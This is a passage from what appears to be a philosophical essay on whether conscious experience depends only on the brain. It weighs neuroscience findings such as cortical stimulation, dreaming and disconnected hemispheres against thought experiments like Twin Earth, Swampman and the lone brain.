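Even a perfect match would leave open which neural activity the experience is identical to. Churchland names three places where researchers have found colour-opponent cells: the output cells of the retina, a relay station between the eye and the cortex, and V4. If the tomato experience is identical to a pattern in the retina, it can't also be identical to a different pattern in V4. The pain studies have the same difficulty, because Coghill and colleagues found several areas whose activity rose in step with the ratings. Similarity of structure won't narrow down the candidates, but researchers could do so by finding out which areas a person can lose without losing the experience.

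A match also doesn't rule out property dualism. If the dualist's laws of nature pair similar patterns with similar colours, they predict stygian blue just as Churchland's identity does. Brown describes a similar reply by Torin Alter, who points out that property dualists expect lawlike connections between the physical and the phenomenal. Churchland draws a comparison with the history of physics, noting that identifying light with electromagnetic waves led people to expect invisible light, which they then found. Hertz's radio waves fit this account, though William Herschel had discovered infrared in 1800, long before anyone made the identification. But the comparison doesn't remove the problem, because nobody was defending a rival theory on which light merely accompanied the waves and had all the same effects.

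Churchland thinks it is confused to complain that he hasn't explained why a given pattern should go with the experience of red rather than some other colour. In his view, asking for a law connecting the two assumes that they are two things, and is as odd as asking why snow always turns up wherever the French find *neige*. He is right that an identity, once established, needs no law to hold it together. But we accept that snow is *neige* because we know how people use the two words, and we accept that temperature in a gas is molecular motion because the motion accounts for everything the temperature does. The opponent cells account only for how colours are arranged. Horst (2005) reaches a similar conclusion in *Modeling, Localization and the Explanation of Phenomenal Properties*. He concludes from case studies that vision science explains some facts about what experience is like but doesn't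 close the explanatory gap.

There is also a more ordinary reason to think the opponent pattern isn't the whole of the experience. Neuroscientists recorded many of these cells in anaesthetised monkeys, and the cells still responded to coloured light even though the monkeys presumably saw nothing. Elsewhere in the same book, Churchland argues that consciousness depends on recurrent connections, which carry signals back to earlier stages of processing. A full account of seeing the tomato's red would have to add some such condition to the three numbers, and the match with Munsell's solid doesn't show what that condition is.

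## Brain stimulation, dreaming and isolated cortex

In the studies of smell and pain, a stimulus outside the head, such as a vapour or a hot probe, caused both the brain activity and the experience. Neuroscientists can also pass a current through the cortex without any such stimulus and find out what the subject experiences. Sleep and some operations for epilepsy cut all or part of the brain off from most of its surroundings. If the brain alone determines experience, the experience should continue for as long as the right brain activity does.

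### Penfield's patients

In 1874 the American physician Robert Bartholow became the first to stimulate the brain of a conscious patient. According to Scientific American, the experiment hurt the patient and probably hastened her death. From the 1930s Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon in Montreal, made stimulation a routine part of surgery for severe epilepsy. The brain has no pain receptors, so once he had numbed the scalp and skull, the patient could stay awake while he touched an electrode to the cortex. The stimulation helped him find where the seizures began and which tissue to leave alone.

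The current regularly produced flashes of colour when applied to the visual cortex and buzzing sounds when applied to the auditory cortex. In the temporal lobe it occasionally produced richer experiences, and John Bickle and the philosopher Ralph Ellis give the figures in "Phenomenology and Cortical Microstimulation", a chapter of *Phenomenology and Philosophy of Mind*, edited by Smith and Thomasson (2005). Penfield and his colleagues explored the temporal lobe in 520 patients, and 40 of them (7.7%) heard voices or music, saw people, or seemed to relive a scene from their past. None of the 612 patients whose surgeons explored other areas had such an experience.

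One patient, D.F., heard music when the surgeon stimulated a certain spot, and again when he did so without warning her. She hummed the tune, and a nurse in the operating room recognised it. D.F. insisted that she "actually heard it" and wasn't just thinking of it.

Penfield concluded that the brain keeps a record of a person's stream of consciousness and that the current replays it. The evidence for this is weak. All the patients had epilepsy, and the current acted close to where their seizures began. After the surgeon removed the stimulated spot, they could still recall what they had experienced, so the brain can't have stored the memory only there. Even so, D.F. heard music when none was playing in the room.

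### Changing what a monkey reports

Penfield's electrode affected huge numbers of neurons at once. William Newsome's group at Stanford used a much finer one, with a current that directly excites only neurons within about 0.085 millimetres of the electrode. They worked in MT, an area of monkeys' visual cortex where neighbouring neurons respond best to movement in the same direction.

A monkey watched dots on a screen, some moving together and the rest at random, and then looked at one of two lights to indicate which way the dots had gone. At nearly every strength of motion, the current made the monkey more likely to choose the direction to which the stimulated neurons responded most strongly, even when half the dots were moving the opposite way. If the current had merely disrupted the neurons, the monkey should have guessed more often. The experimenters rewarded only correct answers, so a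 monkey that could tell the effect of the current from real motion would have had good reason to ignore that effect.

Ken Britten and Richard van Wezel found a similar effect in a neighbouring area, using displays that simulate the view of someone moving forward. When the display showed a course 4° to the right, a monkey chose "right" on 75% of trials. When they also applied current to cells that respond most to a leftward course, it chose "left" on 90%.

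In an experiment by Ranulfo Romo's group in Mexico, a probe vibrated against a monkey's fingertip at one frequency and then at another, and the monkey indicated whether the second was higher or lower. People feel such vibrations as a flutter, and certain neurons in the touch cortex fire in time with them. In 1998 the researchers replaced the second vibration with pulses of current to these neurons, at the frequency the probe would have had. The monkeys did as well with the current as with the probe, and were right on more than 75% of trials when the frequencies differed by only 8 cycles a second.

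In that experiment, the monkeys still had a real touch to remember. In 2000 Romo's group replaced the first vibration with current instead, so a monkey had to remember the effect of the current and compare a later touch with it. The monkeys again did as well as with two real vibrations, reaching 75% correct for differences as small as 4 cycles a second. When the researchers replaced both vibrations, the monkeys did almost as well, though less consistently.

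### From judgments to experiences

Bickle and Ellis use these results to argue that neuroscientists can intervene on phenomenal character itself. The current changed the monkeys' judgments while the dots stayed the same, so the judgments followed the neural activity rather than the dots. Romo's monkeys also switched between current and touch without doing worse. Bickle and Ellis think the best explanation is that the current gave the animals experiences much like those that moving dots and vibrating probes normally produce. If so, stimulating a small cluster of cells can be enough to change what an animal's experience is like.

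Bickle and Ellis agree on this, although Bickle is a ruthless reductionist and Ellis is a physicalist who rejects reduction. Ellis adds that describing an experience and finding its physical cause are separate tasks. D.F. experienced music as really playing, and that description of the experience is correct whatever the electrode was doing.

Newsome's group admitted that they couldn't tell from their results what the monkeys saw. They suspected something like the waterfall illusion, in which still objects seem to drift upwards after one has watched falling water. Studies of people partly solve this problem, because people can describe what they feel. In *Intracortical Microstimulation Elicits Human Fingertip Sensations*, Fifer, McMullen and colleagues (2020) produced feelings in the fingertips by stimulating the cortex. *Proprioceptive and cutaneous sensations in humans elicited by intracortical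 microstimulation* describes feelings of touch and body position.

So it seems that current in the cortex can change experience. But the stimulated cells pass signals on to the rest of an already conscious brain, so it doesn't follow that the experience is the activity of those cells. In *Resisting ruthless reductionism*, Bayne and Fernandez (2005) reject Bickle's attempt to account for consciousness at the level of single cells. The experiments also don't explain why the activity feels as it does, and Penfield's team knew that the current made D.F. hear music only because D.F. told them.

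Tracking theorists can accept all of these results. If certain cells in MT have the function of detecting upward motion, their theory predicts that stimulating those cells will make something seem to move upwards, and that the subject will be misperceiving. It would count against the theory if stimulating cells whose function is to detect one thing produced an experience of another, but neither Newsome nor Romo found such a case.

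### Dreaming and paralysis

An electrical current applied to the brain replaces one sensation and leaves the rest of a person's contact with the world as it was. Dreaming cuts off much more of that contact. The sleeping brain blocks most signals from the senses and inhibits the neurons that move the body, yet people wake up and describe places and conversations from their dreams.

In *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), Bayne, Seth and Massimini discuss more extreme cases. At certain doses, the anaesthetic ketamine blocks signals from the body and the outside world, so surgeons can operate, but some patients have vivid and even terrifying experiences. In the worst cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an inflammation of the nerves, patients become completely paralysed and lose much of their sensation. They can look brain-dead, but some who recover remember being vividly conscious.

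These cases are strong evidence against the idea that a person must be exploring their surroundings to have an experience, but much weaker evidence against phenomenal externalism in general. People who go blind can still dream visually, but they learned to see in the ordinary way. A tracking theorist can say that a dream of a red tomato has its character because the active brain state long ago acquired the function of detecting red things.

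Sleep also lets researchers compare experience with its absence while the surroundings stay much the same. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, cite two studies in which researchers repeatedly woke people from non-REM sleep, which includes deep sleep. In one, people described a dream after 45% of awakenings, had only a vague sense of having dreamt after 33%, and reported no experience after 22%. In the other, the figures were 34%, 39% and 28%. Reports of no experience tend to follow sleep with strong slow brain waves and little fast activity.

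### Islands of awareness

Dreamers can describe their dreams because they wake up. Bayne and colleagues ask whether brain tissue that can neither receive sensory signals nor produce movement could also have experiences. They call such a case an island of awareness. One candidate is a brain kept functioning outside the body. Researchers have restored some cellular functions in pigs' brains removed up to four hours after death, but they used a solution that suppresses neural activity and saw no organised activity across the brain.

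Hemispherotomy, an operation for children with severe epilepsy, provides a more telling candidate. The surgeon cuts the connections between the diseased hemisphere and the rest of the brain, but leaves that hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply. Patients are plainly conscious afterwards, thanks to the other hemisphere. The disconnected hemisphere receives no signals from the senses, except sometimes from the nose, and controls no muscles, so we can't tell from a patient's behaviour whether it is conscious too.

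| Case | Signals from the senses | Movement | Input to the cortex from deeper brain areas | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulated cortex | Current replaces one sensation | Normal | Yes | At the time, in humans |
| Dreaming | Mostly blocked | Mostly blocked | Yes | On waking |
| Severe Guillain-Barré syndrome | Mostly blocked | None | Yes | Sometimes, after recovery |
| Disconnected hemisphere | None, or only smell | None | None | Never |

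Brain scans of disconnected hemispheres have given mixed results. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* reports that activity in two children's disconnected hemispheres resembled activity in minimally conscious patients. A later study of more patients found that the brain's usual networks, including one active in daydreaming, were still intact, and the researchers thought there might be an island of awareness. But Colombo and colleagues point out that these networks can also persist under general anaesthesia.

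They therefore recorded the EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp, of ten awake children before and after surgery. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large region at the side and back of one hemisphere in the other three. They made the first recording up to a year before the operation, when the children were 2 to 11 years old, and the second 7 to 35 months after it.

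The main measure was the spectral exponent, which describes how the power of the EEG changes with its frequency. Roughly,

power ∝ f^χ

where f is the frequency and χ is the exponent, normally a negative number. If χ is −1, activity at 1 cycle a second has ten times the power of activity at 10 cycles a second. If χ is −2, it has a hundred times the power. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow activity dominates more, as it does in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics.

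In all ten children, the exponent on the disconnected side became more negative after the operation and was lower than on the connected side. When Colombo and colleagues compared the children with 44 healthy ones, the connected side looked awake, whereas the disconnected side fell between N2 and N3, the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep. But the slow waves were smaller and longer than in sleeping children, and there were no spindles, which are short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain.

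Colombo and colleagues, who include Bayne, Seth and Massimini, conclude provisionally that awareness in the disconnected cortex is absent or reduced. That seems the most reasonable interpretation, but they caution that people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be conscious despite very strong slow waves, and that scalp electrodes can miss small regions with a different pattern.

Bayne and colleagues suggested a more direct test, stimulating the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measuring how complex the response is. This could be risky in tissue prone to seizures. Cecconi, Laureys and Annen (2020), in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, also question whether complexity in isolated tissue would amount to subjective experience. Researchers have checked the measure against people's reports of their own experience, but nobody can report what, if anything, isolated cortex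 experiences.

The disconnected cortex looks asleep, which does little harm to internalism, because the activity of the two hemispheres is so different that they are not intrinsic duplicates. If it had looked awake, that would have been a problem for the view that experience requires continuous interaction with the world. The likely reason for the difference between the hemispheres is also inside the head. Colombo and colleagues attribute the slow waves mainly to the loss of input from below the cortex, because the healthy hemisphere also lost its connections to the other one and its activity didn't slow significantly.

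The result matters more to an identity theorist who identifies experiences with activity in the cortex alone. Bayne and colleagues distinguish two roles the deeper areas might play. These areas might only cause the cortex to enter the right state, as lightning might start a forest fire that a cigarette could also have started. In that case, an artificial stimulus might wake an isolated hemisphere. Or activity in the deeper areas might be part of experience itself, in which case no treatment of the cortex alone would be enough to produce experience.

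### Testing two theories of consciousness

Most neuroscientific theories place the basis of consciousness inside the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a sudden burst of activity called ignition makes it available to many brain systems, with frontal and parietal areas playing a large part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how much the parts of a system affect one another as a unified whole, and its defenders expect the most important areas to be towards the back of the cortex. Both theories allow for islands of awareness, but under different conditions.

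The Cogitate Consortium tested the two theories against each other in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). Supporters of both helped set out the predictions in advance. The researchers then showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or electrodes inside the skull.

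Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible, but the researchers didn't find this. The workspace theory predicted another ignition when the image disappeared, but this was mostly missing. The frontal cortex also carried little information about some features of the images that people could plainly see.

Neither theory did well, but this experiment, like the mouse experiments, didn't test internalism, because it didn't vary the surroundings while holding the brain fixed. A tracking theorist could accept either theory as an account of which brain states do the tracking.

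### Could a vat be anything but a body?

Defenders of the enactive view reject the assumption both theories share. They think consciousness is something a whole organism does in keeping itself alive and dealing with its environment. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) argue for this by asking how one would build a vat that could keep a brain working normally.

The brain would need something like blood, and the supply to each region would have to rise whenever the neurons there became more active. It would also need a pump, a source of oxygen and sugar, and a way to remove waste. Much of the brain's activity arises spontaneously, so the equipment couldn't follow a plan made in advance and would have to respond to the brain from moment to moment.

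Giving the brain normal perceptions would be harder still. The signals a person's brain receives from the eyes depend on how the eyes move, so the vat would have to adjust its signals to every movement the brain tried to make. Thompson and Cosmelli think the best and probably the only way to do this is to give the brain real sensors and moving parts that it controls. The vat would then both maintain itself and act in the world, which would make it a substitute body.

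They conclude that we shouldn't expect an explanation of consciousness in terms of the brain alone. They rely on Susan Hurley's argument that such an explanation requires that we can "unplug" what is inside from what is outside and hold the inside constant. They also think that neuroscientists who look for the neural correlates of experience start too late, by comparing, say, seeing a face with seeing a house in people who are already awake. What makes a creature conscious at all seems to depend on deeper parts of the brain that constantly exchange signals with the rest of the body.

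Ned Block replies that enactivists confuse what causes an experience with what constitutes it. The body may be needed to produce the right neural activity, he argues, but if that activity somehow came about without a body, the experience would occur too. Jesse Prinz adds that nobody has found cells outside the brain that vary with experience in the right way, and that people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that Prinz's evidence concerns particular experiences, not what makes a creature conscious. They also say that Block's disembodied brain would not have experiences, just as a disembodied stomach would not digest.

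The comparison with a stomach assumes much of what is in dispute. Digestion, by definition, happens to food. Seeing a tomato may similarly require a tomato, but the question is whether an experience could be just like seeing a tomato when none is there.

Thompson and Cosmelli also concede that experience could supervene on the brain even if nobody could separate the brain from the body. Their argument is therefore mainly about explanation. Phenomenal internalism could still be true if the rest of the body is part of the basis of experience, since a person's intrinsic duplicate has a matching body as well as a matching brain. Their further claim that perceptual experience is partly an interaction with the environment does conflict with internalism.

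Dreaming and paralysis make this further claim hard to extend to all experience, but they aren't evidence against the claim about the body. A sleeper's brain still regulates breathing and heartbeat, and the disconnected hemisphere still gets its blood from a living body. People with artificial hearts still see and feel, which suggests that the heart is only a cause of experience, but nobody has replaced everything outside the brain at once.

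### Rewired cortex and sensory substitution

Hurley and Alva Noë offered a different argument in *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness* (2003). They asked why activity in one part of the cortex goes with seeing and activity in another part with hearing or touch. One of their cases came from Mriganka Sur's laboratory, which redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally deals with sound. The researchers later trained the ferrets to go to one place for a light and another for a sound, using lights that only the normal hemisphere could detect. When the researchers then showed a light to the rewired hemisphere, the ferrets went to the place for lights.

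Hurley and Noë called this deference, because the function of the cortex follows its new source of input. Cortex can also keep its old function when its input changes. After losing an arm, some people feel a touch on the face as a touch on the missing hand, probably because signals from the face have reached cortex that used to serve the hand. Hurley and Noë proposed that the difference depends on how sensory signals change as the animal moves. When a ferret turns its head, signals from its eyes still change in the way typical of vision, even if they arrive in the auditory cortex.

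Hurley and Noë also appealed to sensory substitution. In the 1960s Paul Bach-y-Rita began building devices that turn the picture from a camera into a pattern of vibrations on a blind person's skin. After practice, users who move the camera themselves can perceive objects in front of them and no longer attend to the vibrations. Hurley and Noë took this as a sign that the users' experience had become more like seeing.

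These findings are a problem for the view that the location of neural activity determines what it feels like, but an internalist needn't hold that view. In the rewired ferrets, the auditory cortex developed cells tuned to the orientation of lines, arranged somewhat as they are in normal visual cortex. So both the neural activity and the source of the signals had changed, and either change could explain why the ferrets treated the light as a light. To refute internalism, Hurley and Noë would need a case in which the same neural activity came with different experiences.

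Block also doubts that the people with cameras have stopped having experiences of touch, since they might be using touch to tell where things are. Even if moving around teaches the brain to produce visual experience, it could be a cause that the brain no longer needs once it has learned. Dreams suggest that this is at least sometimes true.

### Is the experience the tomato?

Riccardo Manzotti thinks the enactive view still makes the brain too central. In *The boundaries and location of consciousness as identity theories deem fit* (Manzotti 2021), he criticises philosophers on both sides for assuming that the mind starts in the brain and then asking how far out it extends, which he calls the fallacy of the centre. An artificial lake couldn't exist without its dam, but the dam isn't part of the lake. Likewise, a brain might be necessary for an experience that is located elsewhere. His own proposal,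 mind-object identity, is that the experience of a tomato is identical to the tomato. This is a physicalist identity theory, but it identifies the experience with something outside the head.

Manzotti and Block can both use the distinction between causes and constituents. Evidence that brain damage affects experience doesn't decide between them, because damage to something that only causes experience can affect it too. Replacing a factor with something quite different is a better test. If the experience stays the same, the factor was probably only a cause. In Romo's experiments, an electric current seems to have replaced both the vibration on the fingertip and the nerve signals it normally produces. This favours Block, though not conclusively, because constituents can be replaced too, like the bricks in a wall.

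Manzotti's view is hardest to believe when the object is missing, as when D.F. heard the tune though no music was playing. He has argued elsewhere that dreams and hallucinations consist of objects the person encountered earlier, which would make D.F.'s experience identical to music that had stopped long before her operation. The colour olo raises a different problem, because the people who saw it had never seen it before. Manzotti could identify olo with the laser light as it affects that particular eye, but then, like a tracking theorist, he would need facts about the eye to explain why the colour looked so unusual.

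### Persons and brains

Maxwell Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Peter Hacker, a philosopher, think much of this debate rests on a misuse of words. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they accuse neuroscientists of the mereological fallacy, which is to say of a part of an animal what makes sense only of the whole animal. In their view, a person's brain doesn't see tomatoes or feel pain, just as a clock's spring doesn't tell the time. We apply such words to creatures whose behaviour can show that they see something or are in pain. If that is part of what the words mean, it makes no sense to ask whether a disconnected hemisphere is aware.

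An internalist can accept most of this. It may well be the person who feels the pain, but whether she feels it could still depend entirely on her brain, as a clock's accuracy depends on its mechanism. An identity theorist can accept most of it too, if he holds that a person's being in pain is the same thing as her being in a certain brain state.

Their appeal to behaviour is harder to accept. A patient with severe Guillain-Barré syndrome may show no sign of awareness and later describe what it was like. Bennett and Hacker can reply that such a patient is a human being, and that human beings normally can show what they feel. That reply works for the patient, but words like "aware" acquired their meanings before anyone had considered disconnected hemispheres, so their ordinary use is a poor guide to whether a disconnected hemisphere has any experience.

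## Thought experiments about physical duplicates

Philosophers imagine two people who are identical atom for atom but have different surroundings or pasts, and compare what the two would think and feel, because no one can run the actual experiment. An imagined case can show what a theory implies and how hard that implication is to believe, but it can't show what a duplicate would actually feel.

### Twin Earth

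Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, attacked the idea that a speaker's state of mind determines what the speaker's words refer to. He meant states that a person could be in even if nothing else existed, which he called psychological states in the narrow sense. He called states like jealousy wide, because a man can't be jealous of his neighbour unless he has a neighbour.

The lakes and rivers of Putnam's Twin Earth contain a liquid with a long chemical formula, which he abbreviated as XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told it apart from water. Oscar lives on Earth at that time and has a double on Twin Earth. Putnam lets us suppose that they are "exact duplicates in appearance, feelings, thoughts, interior monologue". Yet Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O, while his double's refers to XYZ.

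One might object that in 1750 the word "water" referred to anything that looked and tasted like water, and so to both liquids. Putnam replied that someone who points at a lake and says "this is water" means the word to cover only whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the lake. People in 1750 didn't know what made something the same liquid, so they could have applied the word wrongly without realising it.

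Human bodies are more than half water, so the two Oscars can't match atom for atom. Putnam's other examples avoid this difficulty. He admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were exactly the same. But when he said "elm" he referred to elms, because that is what the word refers to in English. If the names were swapped on Twin Earth, his duplicate there would refer to beeches by the same word. Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

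### Arthritis in the thigh

In 1979 Tyler Burge applied an argument similar to Putnam's argument about words to beliefs, and concluded that they depend on other people as well as on the physical environment. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* retells his case, in which a man asks his doctor whether he has arthritis in his thigh. The doctor says that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints, so the man drops the idea and asks what else might be wrong.

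Now imagine that the man's body and history are the same, but that he lives in a community where people also use the word "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh. He says the same words to his doctor, and this time they are true. But Burge argues in *Individualism and the Mental* that the man doesn't believe he has arthritis in his thigh, because neither he nor anyone around him has the concept of arthritis. His belief is about some broader class of ailments. As *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* describes it, the conclusion is that the content of beliefs and desires doesn't supervene on the individual's own states.

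An internalist could answer that the man had his own concept of arthritis, one that covered thighs, so his belief was true on Earth too. But then he should have told the doctor that they were using the word differently. Instead he accepted the correction, which suggests that he meant whatever doctors call arthritis. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, thinks internalists and externalists have both exaggerated what the argument shows.

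Putnam's slogan is also a little misleading. The Notre Dame review points out that, for Burge, meanings can be in the head even though what makes them the meanings they are is partly outside it. Similarly, a sunburn is a condition of the skin, but it counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it. So a particular belief about arthritis could still be an event in the brain. The examples instead threaten the stronger claim that believing one has arthritis is a type of brain state.

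### Narrow content

Many internalists accept what Putnam and Burge say about ordinary content and appeal instead to narrow content, which duplicates are supposed to share. They do this because duplicates behave alike. When Oscar and his double are thirsty, each walks to the nearest well, and it would be odd if psychologists needed two different explanations.

Narrow content is difficult to define. One proposal is that both Oscars are thinking of the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes around here. But the meanings of these words may also depend on the speaker's surroundings, as the meaning of "elm" does. Another proposal treats narrow content as a rule that takes a thinker's surroundings and gives an ordinary content. For the state that the two Oscars share, the rule gives thoughts about H2O on Earth and about XYZ on Twin Earth. This proposal is clear enough, but the rule specifies only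 what the state would be about in each place, and it is debatable whether that is a kind of content.

If psychologists can explain behaviour with narrow content, their explanations could be reduced to facts about the brain alone. Otherwise, the reduction would also have to cover lakes, trees and how other speakers use words.

None of this tests phenomenal internalism, because Putnam stipulated that the Oscars have the same feelings. Testing it requires a case that leaves open whether physical duplicates have the same feelings.

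### Experience as tracking

Tracking theories supply such cases because they make experience depend on a creature's surroundings. Fred Dretske and Michael Tye each published such a theory in 1995. As Pautz explains these theories, a brain state represents a property if that property would cause the state under biologically normal conditions.

Many states of the body track things without being conscious, so Dretske and Tye add that the subject must be able to use the state in thinking. From the start, Dretske explained what counts as normal by what the senses evolved to do, and Tye later adopted a similar account.

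Pautz thinks the best argument for such a theory comes from our experience of shape. A person who hallucinates a tomato seems to see something round, although there is nothing round in front of them and the neurons responsible aren't arranged in a circle. Tracking theorists have a simple explanation: the experience is of something round rather than square because round things normally cause that brain state. It is then natural for them to explain colour the same way, because the red seems to fill the round area.

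### Three duplicates

Suppose that particles in an otherwise empty universe come together by chance to form a brain, which for five minutes is in exactly the neural state of a person looking at a tomato. Philosophers usually call this a brain in a vat, although here there is no vat. Enactivists doubt that anyone could keep a brain working normally without in effect giving it a body, but this one works normally by chance. The brain has no eyes, no ancestors and no species, so no conditions are biologically normal for it. On a tracking theory, its state represents nothing and it experiences nothing.

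In Pautz's version of the Swampman case, an exact duplicate of an ordinary man called Harold forms by chance in a swamp. Swamp Harold walks and talks as Harold does, and will say that tomatoes look red to him. But he has no evolutionary history, so Dretske's theory implies that he has no visual experience. A tracking theorist could avoid this result by giving up the appeal to history, because Swamp Harold's eyes respond to tomatoes, but this wouldn't help with the lone brain, which has no eyes.

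Ned Block invented Inverted Earth, a planet where things have the opposite colours to ours, so the sky is yellow. In the version Pautz uses, peculiar light there has made yellow things send "blue" light to the eye throughout the evolution of the planet's inhabitants. When Harold looks at our sky and his twin looks at the sky on Inverted Earth, the same activity occurs in their retinas and brains. But Harold's brain state has the function of tracking blue, and his twin's has the function of tracking yellow. A tracking theorist has to say that the two skies look different to them, even though Harold and his twin are exactly alike inside.

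### Is internalism obvious?

Many philosophers think these results refute tracking theories. Terry Horgan and John Tienson call the intrinsic nature of experience "self-evident". It is hard to see how one man could have a headache and his exact duplicate not have one. In his original argument from Inverted Earth, Block went further and used internalism as a premise, saying that "we can assume the supervenience of qualia on the brain", but Pautz notes that this is the point in dispute.

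Dretske and Tye admit that internalism is intuitive, but they compare experiences with hearts and fuel gauges. They say that a lump of muscle formed by chance in a swamp wouldn't be a heart, even if it exactly matched a human one, because it didn't evolve to pump blood. A chance duplicate of a fuel gauge wouldn't be a fuel gauge either. People would be wrong to assume that any exact copy of a heart is a heart, as they might at first, and perhaps they are wrong about experience in the same way.

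Pautz finds this comparison weak. Most people give up their first opinion about hearts after a moment's thought, whereas the opinion about headaches tends to persist. Dretske also replies that the best physicalist theories of experience conflict with internalism. But an internalist may be more confident in the intuition than in any of those theories.

Pautz himself objects that internalism was never intuitive. Euclid thought that people see by rays that leave their eyes and land on things. On that theory, seeing a circle differs from seeing a square in what the rays touch, and nothing in the viewer's head has to change. Psychologists have found that many people still believe something like this. Similarly, when someone watches a balloon shrink, the balloon seems to change, rather than something inside the viewer. Pautz suspects that philosophers find internalism obvious because they have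 known for most of their lives that experience depends on the brain.

This seems a good reply to anyone who calls internalism self-evident. It is weaker evidence that ordinary people are externalists, because someone can believe that rays come out of the eyes without ever having thought about physical duplicates. Pautz also allows that headaches may seem intrinsic even if seeing doesn't.

A more modest premise is enough to refute a tracking theory, namely that the lone brain *could* have the tomato experience, even if it wouldn't in every possible case. Brian Loar and Sydney Shoemaker have both argued along these lines. Pautz agrees that this seems possible, but points out that it seems just as possible for a robot to have the experience without any human neural state, which would refute the identity theory. Physicalists have to hold that many such appearances of possibility are misleading,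 so they can't trust the ones that happen to count against their opponents. This is awkward for Loar in particular, because new wave materialists like him spend much of their effort explaining such appearances away.

Pautz takes one other armchair objection more seriously. Suppose the universe had come into existence ten seconds ago, with people already looking at tomatoes. On Dretske's theory, none of these people would see red, because they would have no evolutionary past. That is hard to believe even for someone who thinks experience depends on the surroundings as well as the brain. A red light means "stop" because of conventions people adopted earlier, but whether something looks red now doesn't seem to depend on the past.

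Pautz didn't think this settled the matter either, because someone might devise a tracking theory that doesn't depend on history. He also noted that his three-year-old daughter could recognise a heart without knowing anything about evolution, so perhaps people can likewise know that they are having an experience without knowing everything it depends on. He concluded that only empirical evidence, such as the mismatch between smells and chemicals, can decide between internalism and externalism. He was a little less cautious in *An Argument against Papineau's Qualitative View of Sensory Experience* (2023), which lists the dependence on history as a point against tracking theories, alongside the empirical evidence.

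### What the lone brain costs the internalist

Pautz's claim that reductive internalists have no physical relation to offer between a brain and the roundness it represents rests on an argument about the lone brain. Let N be the neural state that an identity theorist takes the tomato experience to be, and suppose that the lone brain is in N. The argument is then:

1. The lone brain has the tomato experience.
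2. Having that experience involves representing roundness.
3. So the lone brain stands in a relation to roundness, the relation of representing it.
4. The lone brain has no suitable physical relation to roundness.
5. So representing, in this sense, is not a physical relation.

A suitable relation would be a physical one that explains why the brain's experience is of something round rather than square. The brain has many trivial relations to roundness, such as not being perfectly round, but it lacks a suitable one.

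Tracking theorists reject step 1 of the argument. They can even argue in reverse that the lone brain can't be having the tomato experience, since it has no such relation to roundness. Identity theorists can't do this, because their theory entails that anything in N has the experience.

### Does the experience have to be of something round?

To support step 2, Pautz contrasts the tomato experience with the sentence "a round thing is present". The same marks could have meant that something triangular was present, or meant nothing at all. But it seems that no one could have exactly the tomato experience while seeming to see a triangle moving to the right. Pautz adds that the lone brain is mistaken about its surroundings, or "tricked", as Block puts it. If its experience represented nothing, it is hard to see what the mistake would be. Block also thinks that some visual experiences have spatial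 content by their nature, though he denies that this content is all there is to them.

Twin Earth provides a possible counterexample to internalism. Suppose tomatoes there are egg-shaped, and people who look at them have the experience we have when we look at round ones. Their experience might seem to represent an egg shape. Pautz replies on behalf of the internalist that these people could be suffering from a mild illusion, because their tomatoes look rounder than they are. But if the brain alone determines which shapes people seem to see, internalists need to explain why the shapes we seem to see usually match the real ones. David Chalmers can avoid this problem, since he thinks modern physics gives us reason to doubt that anything has the kind of roundness we seem to see. On his view, the people on both planets are wrong. Pautz acknowledges that internalists who think tomatoes really are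 round still have to explain the match.

Papineau, an identity theorist, rejects step 2. In their exchange, Pautz used the example of seeing an orange move slowly to the right. He claimed that any correct definition of this experience must contain the words "round" and "moving to the right", just as any definition of the Japanese flag must mention a round red area. A description of which neurons fire, and when, wouldn't contain those words. In *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, Papineau (2023) answers that experience has a rich internal structure but doesn't represent anything by its nature. In ordinary people it represents round things because of how their brains interact with the world. On his view, the lone brain would have the same experience, but that experience would represent nothing.

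Papineau admits that this conflicts with common sense, but thinks common sense is a poor guide here. If a box looks further away than an orange, nobody would say that the box part of the experience is itself further away. The moon looks bigger near the horizon than overhead, yet a coin at arm's length covers it equally well in both positions. These are good reasons to deny that parts of an experience are literally large or distant. But Papineau recognises that Pautz claims only that the experience represents such properties.

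Papineau still has to explain why roundness seems so central to the experience. Pautz considers one explanation, that people confuse what an experience is with what usually causes it. But if objects of different shapes regularly gave people headaches, nobody would conclude that the headaches were experiences *of* those shapes. This seems a strong objection, though Papineau might find a better explanation.

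### Is representing a relation?

Uriah Kriegel and Angela Mendelovici are internalists who resist the move from step 2 to step 3. They agree that the tomato experience is, by its nature, an experience of something round. But they don't believe in properties that exist even when nothing has them, so they deny that having the experience must consist in a relation to such a property. Similarly, a painting can be of a unicorn even though there is no unicorn for it to be related to.

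Pautz replies that the argument doesn't require the experience to be a relation by its nature. If there happens to be a real tomato near the lone brain, then roundness exists on any view that accepts properties, and the brain is related to it by having an experience that is accurate only if something is round. Even if there are no properties, the brain is still related to the objects around it, because its experience is accurate with respect to the tomato and inaccurate with respect to a nearby brick.

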